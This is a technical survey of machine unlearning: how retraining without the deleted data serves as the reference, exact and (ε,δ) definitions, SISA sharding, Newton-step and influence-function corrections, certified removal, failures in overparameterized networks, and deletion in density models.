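# Unlearning in density models and in supervised models, and retraining as the reference point

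## Deleting training data and the retrained model as the yardstick

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as it would have if its developers had never used some of its training data. Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on the records of several thousand patients, and one patient withdraws consent. Deleting the record from the hospital's database is easy, but removing its influence from the model is harder, because the model's parameters still hold whatever it learned from that record. Attackers can sometimes extract details of the training data from a model alone. The usual yardstick for success is the model the hospital would get by retraining from scratch without that patient's record.

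The term "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, asked how a learning system could forget a piece of data and everything derived from it. Their motives included removing malicious examples planted by attackers, but erasure law did most to launch the field. The European Union's highest court had recognised a "right to be forgotten" in 2014, and Google had removed 171,183 links by October of that year. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, traces the early research mainly to the same right in Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's privacy regulation, and notes that nobody proposed it with machine learning in mind. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) open *Making AI Forget You* with an email that one of them had received from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million people. The email said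 that some participants had withdrawn and that researchers could no longer use their data.

### Predictors and density models

The training set D consists of the forget set F, whose influence must be removed, and the retain set R, which is everything else. A training algorithm A takes a dataset and returns a model, so A(D) is the original model and A(R) is the retrained model. Training is usually random because the weights start at random values and the examples arrive in random order. A(D) is therefore one draw from the distribution of models the procedure could produce.

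What it means to match A(R) depends on the kind of model. A predictor is a supervised model that takes an input, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a label, a number or a probability for each label. A density model represents the probability distribution that the data came from, and people use it mainly to draw new samples. In *Approximate Data Deletion in Generative Models*, Kong and Alfeld (2022) note that the goal of deletion is to match a function for a predictor and a distribution for a density model. They also note that the available evidence differs. Anyone with access to a predictor can run it on the deleted patient's X-ray and see the output, but in the setting they study, the user of a generative model can only draw samples and examine them.

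Some density models will also return a probability density for any point one cares to ask about. Kernel density estimation is the simplest of these. It places a small Gaussian bump K over each of the N training points and averages them:

p(x) = (1/N) · Σᵢ K(x − xᵢ)

To retrain such a model without one point, one only has to drop that point's bump and divide by N − 1. Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, are much harder to compare with a retrained model. A GAN has a generator network that turns random noise into, for example, an image, and a second network that is trained to distinguish those images from real ones. After training, one can draw any number of images from the generator, but no formula gives the probability of a particular image. Kong and Alfeld note that without an explicit likelihood, it is unclear how to test whether a model's samples come from the original or the retrained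 distribution, even after retraining.

Language models fit the descriptions of both density models and supervised models. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) formalises a language model as a map from a prompt to a probability distribution over responses. A tester can therefore query the model like a predictor, compute the likelihood of a particular response and draw samples.

### Why retraining became the standard

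Ginart and colleagues point out that every learning algorithm already provides one deletion method, which is to run it again on the remaining data. Retraining uses neither F nor the original model, which F helped to shape. F therefore cannot influence the new model, and nobody has to estimate how much of its influence remains.

The alternative is to measure an example's effect on the model and remove it, which is very hard for neural networks. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, give several reasons. Each weight update depends on all the updates before it, so an early example affects every later step, including steps that process other people's data. Training also involves randomness at many points. Finally, it can settle on any of many models that fit the data about equally well, which makes it difficult to connect a given example with the resulting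 model.

Even when a model's weights are close to those of the retrained model, they can still reveal that a deleted example was in the training data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a linear regression in which each training example uses a single input coordinate that no other example uses. If training starts from zero weights, the weight on coordinate i ends up non-zero if example i was in the data and stays at exactly zero if it was not. A deletion method that shrinks this weight to 0.001 brings it very close to its value in the retrained model, but anyone who looks at the weight can tell that the example was there.

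Retraining gives the data owner a certificate of removal, as Bourtoule and colleagues say, but the certificate applies to the procedure and cannot be checked from the finished weights. Liu illustrates this with a regression fitted to points that lie on a perfect line. Removing one point and fitting again gives the same line. Because two different datasets can lead to the same model, an outsider who sees only the weights cannot confirm that a deletion took place. The certificate therefore depends on the service provider being honest, which Bourtoule and colleagues assume.

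Unlearning without the retain set R is difficult when different datasets yield the same trained model. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies deletion procedures that receive only the trained model and the forget set. It shows that datasets with the same trained model can require very different models after the same examples are deleted. For example, suppose the "model" is the largest number in the dataset. The sets {4, 9} and {7, 9} both produce 9, but after the 9 is deleted, the right answer is 4 for the first set and 7 for the second. No procedure that starts from the number 9 alone can get both right. Retraining can, because it starts from R.

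For these reasons, the retrained model has become the default reference. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) criticizes its use as an unquestioned "golden baseline" but acknowledges that retraining is by construction independent of both F and the original model.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Cao and Yang already judged deletion by comparing the resulting system with a retrained one. They called deletion complete if the two systems gave the same prediction on every possible input, and in practice they measured the share of test inputs on which the predictions agreed. For randomised training, they required only that the result agree with one of the models that retraining might have produced. This is rather lenient, because a deletion method could pass by always returning the same convenient model, even if retraining produces that model only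 once in a million runs.

Ginart and colleagues closed that gap by comparing whole distributions. Write U for an unlearning procedure, which takes the original model, the forget set and possibly the training data, and returns an unlearned model. Unlearning is exact if

U(A(D), F, D) and A(R) have the same probability distribution,

for every dataset and every deletion. The condition concerns the frequency with which each possible model turns up. Two particular runs need not give the same weights, any more than two retraining runs would with different random seeds.

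Exactness is a demanding condition, and for most large models only some form of retraining meets it. The common relaxation borrows its form from differential privacy. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, call a procedure (ε, δ)-unlearning if two inequalities hold for every set E of possible outcomes:

Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(R) ∈ E] + δ

Pr[A(R) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ E] + δ

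(In their full version, both models pass through a publishing step before they are compared.) Suppose ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other. If retraining yields a model with some property 20% of the time, such as assigning the deleted patient a high cancer risk, then unlearning must yield such a model between 18.1% and 22.1% of the time. At ε = 1 the guarantee is much weaker, and the range widens to between 7.4% and 54.4%.

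Both inequalities are necessary because deletion can leave traces in two ways. Unlearning might often produce models that retraining almost never produces, which the upper inequality limits, or it might almost never produce models that retraining often produces, which the lower inequality limits. The term δ allows for rare failures. With δ = 0.01, an outcome that retraining could never produce may still occur in one out of a hundred unlearning runs. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and unlearning is exact.

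The definition leaves some choices open. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, use a variant by Sekhari and colleagues in which the reference is the retrained model after it has gone through the deletion procedure with an empty request. If that procedure adds noise to the weights, the reference gets noise too. The outcomes in E can be weights or outputs. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Unlearning*, call it strong unlearning when the distributions of weights nearly match and weak unlearning when only the final outputs do, and they warn that weak unlearning gives no assurance about what the weights still contain. The mathematics also doesn't determine which ε is small enough, and there is no agreed answer to Liu's question of who decides.

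### The target is a counterfactual, so correct answers may survive

Under the definitions of unlearning, if the retrained model gets a deleted example right, the unlearned model should too, as *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) explains. People new to the subject often expect an unlearned model to fail on the data it has forgotten. But a model that has never seen a particular photograph of a cat will still usually recognise the cat, because it has seen plenty of others. Deletion should remove only the extra knowledge that came from training on that photograph.

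A score from Feldman, which Triantafillou and colleagues quote, measures how much including an example in the training data raises a model's probability of outputting that example's label. For an example with input x and label y, it is the probability that a model trained on D outputs y when given x, minus the same probability for a model trained on D without the example. If the two probabilities for an ordinary cat photograph are 99% and 98%, successful unlearning lowers the probability of the correct label by only one percentage point. If a cat photograph is mislabelled as a chair, a model may learn to output "chair" when the photograph is in its training data, but hardly any model would do so otherwise. The score is then close to one, and the model should almost never output "chair" for that photograph after deletion.

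Cao and Yang had seen the converse too: if the retrained system gives a wrong answer and the unlearned system gives the same wrong answer, nothing has gone amiss. For language models the confusion has practical effects. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, observe that many evaluations count it as forgetting when a model no longer produces the reference answer to questions about the forget set. A model that refuses all such questions gets a perfect score. But the retrained model might well have given partly correct answers, so the refusals take the model further from the target. They can also defeat the purpose where privacy is concerned, since a model that goes conspicuously blank on one patient's record tells an outsider which record somebody wanted gone. (Whether "unlearning" should also cover the removal of whole concepts or dangerous abilities is a separate dispute.)

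### The cost of retraining, and training in shards

Retraining is the obvious way to delete data cleanly, but it can take too much time and computation. When Cao and Yang tested Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, retraining it after removing a single polluted sample took more than a day. Their shortcut took less than a second. It worked because Zozzle's classifier relies on simple counts, such as how many malicious programs contain a given feature, and a sample can be subtracted from those counts. Neural networks have no equally simple way to remove a sample. Kong and Alfeld mention retraining times of days or weeks for modern generative models, and *Causal Routing for Unlearning* treats retraining a large language model as computationally infeasible.

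Deletion requests also keep arriving, so a company that honoured each one separately would have to keep retraining. Liu suggests collecting requests and satisfying them together at the next scheduled retraining, which many providers carry out anyway to keep their models current. That seems sensible where the law allows the delay. But the company then has to keep its training data indefinitely, which Huang and Canonne count as a privacy risk in itself because stored data can be stolen. Xu and colleagues note that retraining may be impossible in federated learning, where the data stay on users' own devices.

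Bourtoule and colleagues developed a method that keeps the exactness of retraining but takes less computation. The method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), changes how the original model is trained. The provider splits the data at random into S shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange of information between them. The models answer queries by vote. When a deletion request arrives, the provider retrains only the model whose shard held the example. With 20 shards, this means retraining on about 5% of the data.

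Slicing shortens retraining a little further. Within each shard, training starts on one slice of the data, then continues on two slices, then three, and the provider saves the weights before adding each new slice. If the deleted data is in the seventh slice, training can resume from the weights saved after the sixth. For a single request at a random position, slicing speeds up retraining by at most 1.5× on average, because the later stages, which take longer, nearly always have to run again.

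The advantage of sharding shrinks as requests pile up. If K requests arrive in one batch and fall on shards at random, the expected number of examples to retrain on is

N · (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

With 20 shards and 8 requests, the provider can expect to retrain on about a third of the dataset. With 60 requests the share is about 95%, and the provider might as well retrain from scratch. This agrees with the rule of thumb from Bourtoule and colleagues' experiments that the gains last while there are fewer than three times as many requests as shards. That limit may be less restrictive in practice than it sounds, since they cite evidence that real requests amount to something like one in a million data points.

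The price is accuracy, since each model sees only a fraction of the data. The experiments below used 20 shards of 50 slices each.

| Dataset | Requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63× | under 2 points |
| SVHN (house-number digits) | 18 | 2.45× | under 2 points |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 39 | 1.36× | 19.45 points (top-5) |

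The ImageNet row shows a poor trade-off, with a fifth of the accuracy lost to save about a quarter of the time. Bourtoule and colleagues recover much of the loss by starting from a network already trained on public images. With this change, the gap in top-5 accuracy falls below one point on CIFAR-100, a smaller image dataset, with 10 shards. The approach helps only if nobody asks for any of the public images to be deleted.

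SISA is exact relative to its own training procedure. After a deletion, the ensemble has the same distribution as a sharded ensemble trained from scratch on R. A single large network trained on R is a different and often better model, so a provider using SISA can meet the definition and still have lost accuracy by sharding, before any deletion request arrives.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) confirms this exactness only for deletion requests that do not depend on the published models. If people inspect the model and ask for deletion because it seems to reveal too much about them, their requests depend on how the data was randomly split into shards, and the split that remains no longer resembles a fresh one. Neel and colleagues also cite work by Chen and colleagues showing that an attacker with copies of the model from before and after a deletion can compare them and infer that the deleted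 example was in the training data. No definition based on retraining excludes this attack, because each compares the new model with a hypothetical retrained one and does not account for the old model still in circulation.

*SoK* (2026), a survey, lists papers on better ways to divide the data into shards, and others that use adapters, small trainable additions to a larger network, to reduce the computation needed for retraining. *IDSISA* (2026) clusters similar examples and assigns them to shards using estimates of each example's influence. Combining the shards' models by voting, however, makes sense only for predictors. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) applied SISA to models that generate synthetic data, so it drew samples from each shard's model and pooled them.

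### Why a differentially private learner is already close

A training algorithm is differentially private if its output hardly depends on any single example. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and every set E of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Let D′ be D with one example missing. Then the inequality, which also holds with D and D′ exchanged, is the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning for a deletion procedure that does nothing. Guo and colleagues conclude that a private learner satisfies their removal criterion with no removal step, since no single example had much influence on the model to begin with.

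Exact deletion does not imply privacy. A nearest-neighbour classifier answers a query by looking up the most similar stored examples. It is not private at all, because it stores its training data directly, yet erasing a stored example deletes it exactly. Ginart and colleagues note that even an operation that prints out the entire remaining dataset could count as valid deletion.

Bourtoule and colleagues argue that an example has not been deleted if it still has even a small influence on the model. Differentially private training therefore does not qualify, because each example may still contribute something at any ε above zero, and at ε = 0 the model could not learn from its data at all. This follows if deletion means exact unlearning. The (ε, δ) definition, however, already tolerates a small residual influence, and it would be odd to accept that influence from a deletion algorithm but reject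 it from a private learner. The practical objections seem stronger. Guo and colleagues report that most private models lose a good deal of accuracy even when ε is large, and according to Huang and Canonne, deployed systems typically use values well above 1. At ε = 8, the definition allows an outcome to be almost 3,000 times more likely under one procedure than under the other.

The protection also wears thin as deletions accumulate. Each further missing example multiplies the bound by another e^ε, so with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 a factor of 1.105 for one deletion grows to 2.7 for ten and 148 for fifty. Huang and Canonne worked out how many deletions such an approach can absorb before accuracy suffers. For n training examples, d parameters, a tolerated increase α in expected error and a broad class of convex losses, the number is on the order of

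n · ε · α / √(d · log(1/δ))

and they prove that in the worst case no method does better unless it stores extra information about the training data besides the model. Methods designed for deletion may store such information, and they scale better. In the bounds that *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) sets side by side, the guaranteed number of deletions falls with the square root of d for private learners and only with its fourth root for purpose-built methods. Make the model ten thousand times larger and the first guarantee shrinks a hundredfold, the second tenfold.

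## Editing a supervised predictor toward the retrained model

For some predictors, a provider can use the trained model's weights to calculate, exactly or almost exactly, the weights that retraining would produce. This calculation works best for linear models and has serious problems with deep networks.

### One Newton step

Training usually means minimising a loss, which adds up the model's errors on the individual examples. Write L_R(w) for the loss on the retain set and L_F(w) for the loss on the forget set, where w stands for the weights. The original weights w* minimise the sum L_R + L_F. At a minimum the gradient, or vector of slopes, is zero, so

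∇L_R(w*) = −∇L_F(w*)

Before the deletion, the two gradients cancel. Once the forget set is gone, the retain-set gradient remains, and w* is no longer at a minimum. Retraining would find the weights at which ∇L_R is zero. To estimate them, one can approximate this gradient by a straight line around w*:

∇L_R(w) ≈ ∇L_R(w*) + H_R · (w − w*)

Here H_R is the Hessian of the retain-set loss at w*, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the rate at which each slope changes as each weight changes. Setting the right-hand side to zero and solving for w gives

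w_new = w* − H_R⁻¹ · ∇L_R(w*)

This is one step of Newton's method from the original weights. By the first equation, the provider can compute the gradient from the deleted examples alone and needs the retained data only for H_R.

When the model y = wx is fitted to the points (1,1), (2,2) and (3,9) with half the squared error as the loss, the best weight is w = 32/14 = 2.286. After the third point is deleted, the retain-set loss has gradient 5w − 5, which is 6.429 at the old weight, and second derivative 1² + 2² = 5. The Newton step gives 2.286 − 6.429/5 = 1, the slope of the line through the two remaining points. One step reaches the retrained weight exactly because the gradient is linear in w. In logistic regression the gradient is not linear in the weights, so one step lands near the retrained weights but not on them.

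### The influence-function shortcut

H_R depends on which examples are removed, so each request generally needs a new matrix inversion, which takes on the order of d³ operations for d weights. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, avoid this by using the Hessian H_D of the full training loss, which the provider can invert once, before any request arrives. In the example, H_D is 14, and the shortcut gives 2.286 − 6.429/14 = 1.827, which is only 36% of the way from the original weight to the retrained weight.

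The shortfall comes from extrapolation. Suppose the deleted point has weight v in the loss, where v = 1 counts it fully and v = 0 removes it. The best fit is then w = (5 + 27v)/(5 + 9v). The influence-function estimate uses the rate of change at v = 1, which is 0.459, for the whole range from v = 1 to v = 0. But the rate rises as v falls, reaching 3.6 at v = 0.

Large outliers make this worse. *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models* (Izzo, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proves that the influence update shrinks to zero as the deleted point grows. If the third point is (30, 90), the full fit is 2.989 and the influence update moves it only to 2.978.

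(The names are a trap for readers. Guo and colleagues call their update an influence function although they use H_R, and *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) prints the same update with H_D.)

For less extreme data, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) derives the typical errors in logistic regression on random Gaussian inputs. With n examples, d features and k random deletions, the Newton step's distance from the retrained weights is on the order of kd/n², up to logarithmic factors. When d is much larger than k, the influence function's error is about √(d/k) times as large, which is roughly a factor of ten for 400 features and four deletions.

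The shortcut is still used because it takes so little compute. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* used a version of it to delete 5,000 handwritten digits, about 40% of the training set, from a logistic regression. This was about 2,000 times faster than Newton steps with a fresh Hessian for each request, and test accuracy fell very little. But the experiment did not measure how far the edited model was from a retrained one, and the paper's bound on that distance grows with the square of the share deleted. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) describes a method with most of the shortcut's speed and much of the Newton step's accuracy.

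### The projective residual update

Even the shortcut multiplies a d × d matrix by a vector, which takes on the order of d² operations. Izzo and colleagues' own method, the projective residual update, takes about k²d operations for k deleted examples. It uses the fact that, in linear regression, one can calculate what the retrained model would predict for a deleted example without retraining.

In the example, the original fit predicts 6.857 at x = 3, which is 2.143 below the label of 9. The point's leverage, meaning the effect of its label on the prediction at that point, is 9/14. Dividing 2.143 by 1 − 9/14 gives 6, so the retrained model would predict 3, which is 6 below the label. The update makes the smallest change to the weights that produces this prediction, which gives w = 1.

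With a single weight, this update recovers the retrained model. With many weights, it can only move along directions spanned by the deleted inputs, which it corrects completely. Deleting 50 examples from the training data of a model with 1,500 weights therefore leaves at least 1,450 directions unchanged. The table shows results from Izzo and colleagues' tests on synthetic data of this size. Distances are fractions of the original gap to the retrained weights, so 0 is perfect and 1 means no progress.

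| Correction for linear regression | Cost per request | Distance left, 50 ordinary points | Distance left, 50 points scaled up 100× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton step (H_R) | kd² | 0 | 0 |
| Influence function (H_D) | d² | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| Projective residual update | k²d | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The projective update looks poor on ordinary points when judged by distance from the retrained weights. Distance can mislead, so Izzo and colleagues added a second test, in which they gave the deleted examples an extra feature that predicts their labels perfectly and is zero in all other examples. A model retrained with any regularisation puts no weight on that feature. With 100 deletions and sparse data, in which most features of an example are zero, the projective update removed the whole weight, while the influence method left 98% of it. On a set of Yelp reviews, the influence method came closer to the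 retrained weights overall but failed to remove the planted feature. For somebody who wants a private attribute gone, removing that feature matters more than overall closeness to the retrained weights.

The speed advantage is largest for small requests. With 3,000 features and one deletion, the projective update was over 3,000 times faster than retraining, and the influence method was about 360 times faster. With 50 deletions, the influence method was faster than the projective update.

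### Certified removal

None of these corrections guarantees a limit on what an observer could learn. After a Newton step in logistic regression, a small gradient usually remains, and its direction may reveal something about the deleted example. Guo and colleagues bound this remaining gradient and hide it with noise, which yields the (ε, δ) guarantee.

Their method requires a strongly convex loss, one that curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. A linear model with a convex loss meets this requirement once the provider adds a penalty (λn/2)·‖w‖² on large weights. The loss then has exactly one minimum, and its Hessian always has an inverse. If the curvature is at least μ and the gradient has length g, the weights are within g/μ of the minimum, so a small gradient means that the weights are close to the minimum.

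For logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1, the gradient left after one deletion is at most

1 / (λ² · (n − 1))

With 10,001 examples and λ = 0.01, this bound equals 1, which is of little use because the gradient of the deleted example's logistic loss was already at most 1. Guo and colleagues therefore derive a second bound from the actual data, and it was several orders of magnitude smaller in their experiments.

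The provider adds the noise during the original training, as a random linear term b·w in the loss. If the Newton step leaves a gradient u, the corrected weights are exactly those that retraining would produce with b − u in place of b. An observer who does not know b cannot confidently tell the corrected model from a retrained one, provided that b and b − u are about equally likely. With Gaussian noise, the standard deviation must be c/ε times the bound on u, where δ = 1.5 · e^(−c²/2). For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, it must be about 4.4 times the bound. Linear regression needs no noise because u is zero.

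Each deletion adds to the leftover gradient. The provider adds up the bounds on this gradient and retrains when the total exceeds what the noise can hide. More noise allows more deletions but lowers accuracy. Guo and colleagues tested this on a million photographs of scenes, with a linear classifier on top of a network that had learned from public images. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%, but the model could handle over 10,000 deletions before retraining. Each deletion took about half a second, compared with 124 seconds to retrain the classifier. Some deletions add more to the total than others. Among handwritten digits, oddly shaped 3s and 8s required the largest updates. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* cites work by Marchant and colleagues in which an attacker made the scheme highly inefficient by planting training data.

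### When one step is not enough

A single Newton step works well when examples far outnumber parameters. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) studies models in which the two numbers grow in proportion. In these models, the noise needed to hide the error of one step spoils the predictions even when only one example is deleted, but two steps are enough to avoid this.

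Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, extended the analysis to a long stream of deletions that removes a fixed share of the data. The number of steps per deletion depends on what the provider may keep and on what the guarantee covers:

| | Guarantee for each released model separately | Guarantee for the whole series of releases |
|---|---|---|
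| Provider keeps the noise-free weights privately | 1 | 2 |
| Provider keeps only the published, noisy weights | 2 | 3 |

The second row needs more steps because the noise from each release enters the starting point of the next correction. In the easiest case, Shang and colleagues need one step where Zou and colleagues needed two. Zou and colleagues probably needed the extra step because their stricter guarantee, which has no δ, requires much larger noise in high dimensions.

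How far the weights have to move also depends on how unusual the deleted data is. For a standard squared penalty, Doikov and Koloskova (2026) show in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* that the distance is at most the share of data deleted, times a measure of the retrained model's error on that data, divided by the strength of the penalty. So if the retrained model predicts the deleted examples well, the weights need to move only a little. The paper's algorithm takes as many Newton steps as necessary and keeps its guarantee even when the original and retrained models are far apart, though the proof covers only linear models.

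All these certificates assume that retraining would use the same settings as the original training. Providers often choose settings such as the penalty strength by cross-validation, which compares them on held-out portions of the training data. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* proves by example that the guarantee can then fail. A model estimates an average, either with no penalty or with a penalty so strong that the estimate is always 0. The data are 99 values of −0.01 and one value of 100. Cross-validation picks the strong penalty, because without it the 100 would distort the estimates for the other values.

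The owner of the 100 asks for its deletion. Cross-validation on the remaining data would set the penalty to zero, and the retrained model would return −0.01. The correction keeps the old penalty and returns 0. The two predictions differ by 1/n, or 0.01, but the certificate's noise is sized for errors on the order of 1/n², or 0.0001. Repeating the cross-validation would solve the problem, but it requires training many models, which is the computation the correction was meant to avoid.

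### What fails in deep networks

A model with two weights shows most of the difficulty of editing a predictor toward the retrained model. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The retained example has input (1, 0) and label 1, and the deleted example has input (0, 1) and label 5. Starting from zero, gradient descent on both examples reaches the weights (1, 5), and on the retained example alone it reaches (1, 0). At (1, 5) the model fits both examples exactly, so the loss gradient for each is zero. A Newton step or an influence update is therefore also zero, and leaves the weights at (1, 5) instead of moving them to (1, 0).

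Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) prove in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* that, in general, if a model fits all its training data perfectly, an update built from the loss gradients at the original weights changes nothing, apart from any noise it adds. Large networks often come close to this condition. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) cites studies in which large networks fit every training label, with a gradient near zero for each example. If a network does not fit its data perfectly, there is still some gradient for the update to use.

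The second difficulty is the Hessian. In the two-weight model, the retain-set loss is flat in w₂, so H_R is singular and has no inverse. A deep network's loss can also curve downward in some directions, where a Newton step may increase the loss. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* describes how Zhang and colleagues add a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian. This makes the Hessian invertible but shortens the step. In the earlier regression, adding 5 would give w = 1.643 instead of 1. In the two-weight model, it would not help, because the gradient is still zero.

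The retained data also no longer determine a single set of weights to move toward. Every model (1, w₂) fits the retained example, and which one training finds depends on the starting weights and, in deep networks, on the order of the examples. Block and colleagues therefore aim for the simplest model that fits the retained data, for instance the one with the smallest weights. Their method shrinks the weights while moving only in directions that, to a first approximation, leave predictions on the retained data unchanged. In the two-weight model, it reduces w₂ to 0 and reaches (1, 0). In a deep network, ordinary retraining may not produce the simplest model, so the method may be moving toward a different model than retraining would produce.

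The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries. Most methods for large models therefore do without it and raise the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) shows that this leads away from the retrained model. In the three-point regression, minimising the retain-set loss minus a tenth of the deleted point's loss gives w = 0.561. Subtracting half of it gives w = −17. Zhao and colleagues also tuned several methods on handwritten digits to the same forget-set loss as the retrained model, and the outputs still differed widely.

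### Can a certificate cover every starting point?

Some certificates for deep networks avoid these problems by relying on noise alone. *SoK* lists several, along with approximate Newton updates, but still counts non-convex losses as a barrier to use at scale. In noisy fine-tuning, which Koloskova and colleagues introduced in 2025, the provider first shrinks the weights, if necessary, to fit within a fixed radius. The provider then continues training on the retain set, capping the size of each gradient and adding fresh Gaussian noise at every step. After enough steps, the noise makes the final weights depend so little on the starting weights that they reveal little about the forget set.

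The noise can also destroy the model's accuracy. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, report that a small image classifier fell from 88% accuracy to below 20% and did not recover after 300 more fine-tuning steps. They attribute part of the problem to the certificate, which guarantees nearly indistinguishable results from any two starting points within the radius.

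Suppose that noisy fine-tuning turns the original model into an accurate unlearned one in T steps, far fewer than retraining needs. The certificate covers every starting point, so the provider could start from random weights instead, and the probability of a poor result would be at most e^ε times what it was before, plus 2δ. If starting from the original model gives a poor result 5% of the time and ε is 1, starting from random weights would do so at most about 14% of the time. But turning random weights into an accurate model in T steps amounts to retraining in T steps, which contradicts the assumption that retraining takes much longer. Noisy fine-tuning with a certificate this broad therefore cannot be both accurate and much faster than retraining.

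Dolgova and Stich call this a structural tension rather than a strict impossibility. They assume that training to a slightly less reliable standard takes about as long as training to the original one, which may not hold for every model. The argument also weakens quickly as ε grows, and at ε = 8 it applies only if the original failure rate is below about 0.03%.

To remedy this, they certify only the comparison that matters, between the original model and the retrained one. They replace the fixed radius with an estimate of how far apart these two models usually are. To get the estimate, they trained ten pairs of models with the same initial weights, random seeds and data order. They trained one model in each pair on the full data and the other on the same data with retained examples in place of the deleted ones. They then set the noise using a conservative summary of the ten distances. They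 also divide the weights into blocks and add noise to one block at a time. This doesn't reduce the noise on each weight, but with four equal blocks it halves the total disturbance at each step.

The method took 0.85 minutes to delete one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, while retraining took 46 minutes. Test accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 86.1% for the retrained model. The 0.85 minutes exclude the ten pairs of training runs used for calibration, so the method saves time overall only if one calibration serves many requests. A substantially different kind of deletion needs a new calibration. Ten pairs are also too few to establish that much larger distances are rare, and the certificate is valid only if the estimate is correct. If later runs show that the estimate was too low, the provider can calculate a weaker guarantee for the same model without repeating the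 deletion.

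## What changes when the model is a probability density

Deletion is often harder to check in a density model than in a predictor because, as Kong and Alfeld point out, the target is a whole distribution and the user may only be able to draw samples.

Suppose a patient wants to know whether a hospital's image generator can still produce her X-ray after the hospital has deleted it from the model. She cannot look up the probability of a given image, so she has to generate images and search them for her X-ray. If the generator produces a close copy once in a million draws, she needs about 4.6 million draws for a 99% chance of seeing one. Even then, the copy is evidence that the deletion failed only if a generator retrained without her X-ray would produce it less often.

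This problem is more serious for some types of density model than for others. Score-based models, which learn the direction in which the density rises, produce good samples, but *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) notes that recovering the density itself is usually intractable. Autoregressive models, which generate output piece by piece, provide both samples and densities, as do normalizing flows, which turn random noise into data through reversible steps.

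### Removed probability has to go somewhere

The probabilities in a density model add up to one, so if a deletion lowers the probability in one place, it must raise it in another. For example, a histogram of ten observations, with six in bin A, three in bin B and one in bin C, has probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Deleting the observation in C leaves nine, and the probabilities become (0.667, 0.333, 0). The probabilities of A and B both rise by a factor of 10/9, although their counts did not change.

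Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *Temper-Then-Tilt*, write the original distribution p as a mixture of a retain distribution p_R and a forget distribution p_F, where γ is the share of the data to be forgotten:

p = (1 − γ) · p_R + γ · p_F

Solving for the target gives

p_R = (p − γ · p_F) / (1 − γ)

In the histogram, γ is 0.1 and p_F puts all its probability on bin C. The subtraction empties C, and the division by 0.9 raises A and B. The rise depends only on the fraction of the data deleted. Deleting one record in a million raises the other probabilities by about one part in a million, and deleting half the data doubles the probability of everything the forget set did not contain.

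A predictor that works as a lookup table has no such link between its answers. If it stores a diagnosis for each of three scans, deleting the third leaves the other two unchanged. A predictor may instead return label probabilities, which add up to one separately for each input, so probability taken from "malignant" on one scan goes to the other labels for that scan. In a neural network, an edit for one input usually changes the answers for others, but this is because the inputs share weights.

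Overfitting also affects density models differently. *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that a completely flexible density model, trained to maximise the likelihood of its data, puts all its probability on the training points. If there are N distinct points, each gets 1/N, and a model retrained without one of them gives it probability zero. A supervised model can fit every training label and still predict well on new inputs, so it may well predict a deleted example's label correctly after retraining without it. The more closely a density model fits individual examples, the more its density at an example has to fall when that example is deleted.

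### Density models with cheap, exact deletion

In 2022, Kong and Alfeld described efficient deletion in unsupervised learning, which uses data without labels, as largely an open problem. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote in *On the Limitations and Prospects of Machine Unlearning for Generative AI* that unlearning had been effective in traditional machine learning but that its value for generative AI remained unclear. However, several simple models contradict the idea that densities are inherently harder to edit than predictors.

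To delete a point from a histogram, we subtract one from its bin's count and renormalize by the new total. Kernel density estimation is just as easy, since we only remove the deleted point's kernel and renormalize. Far from that point, the density rises by a factor of N/(N − 1), as it does in the histogram's other bins, and close to the point it falls.

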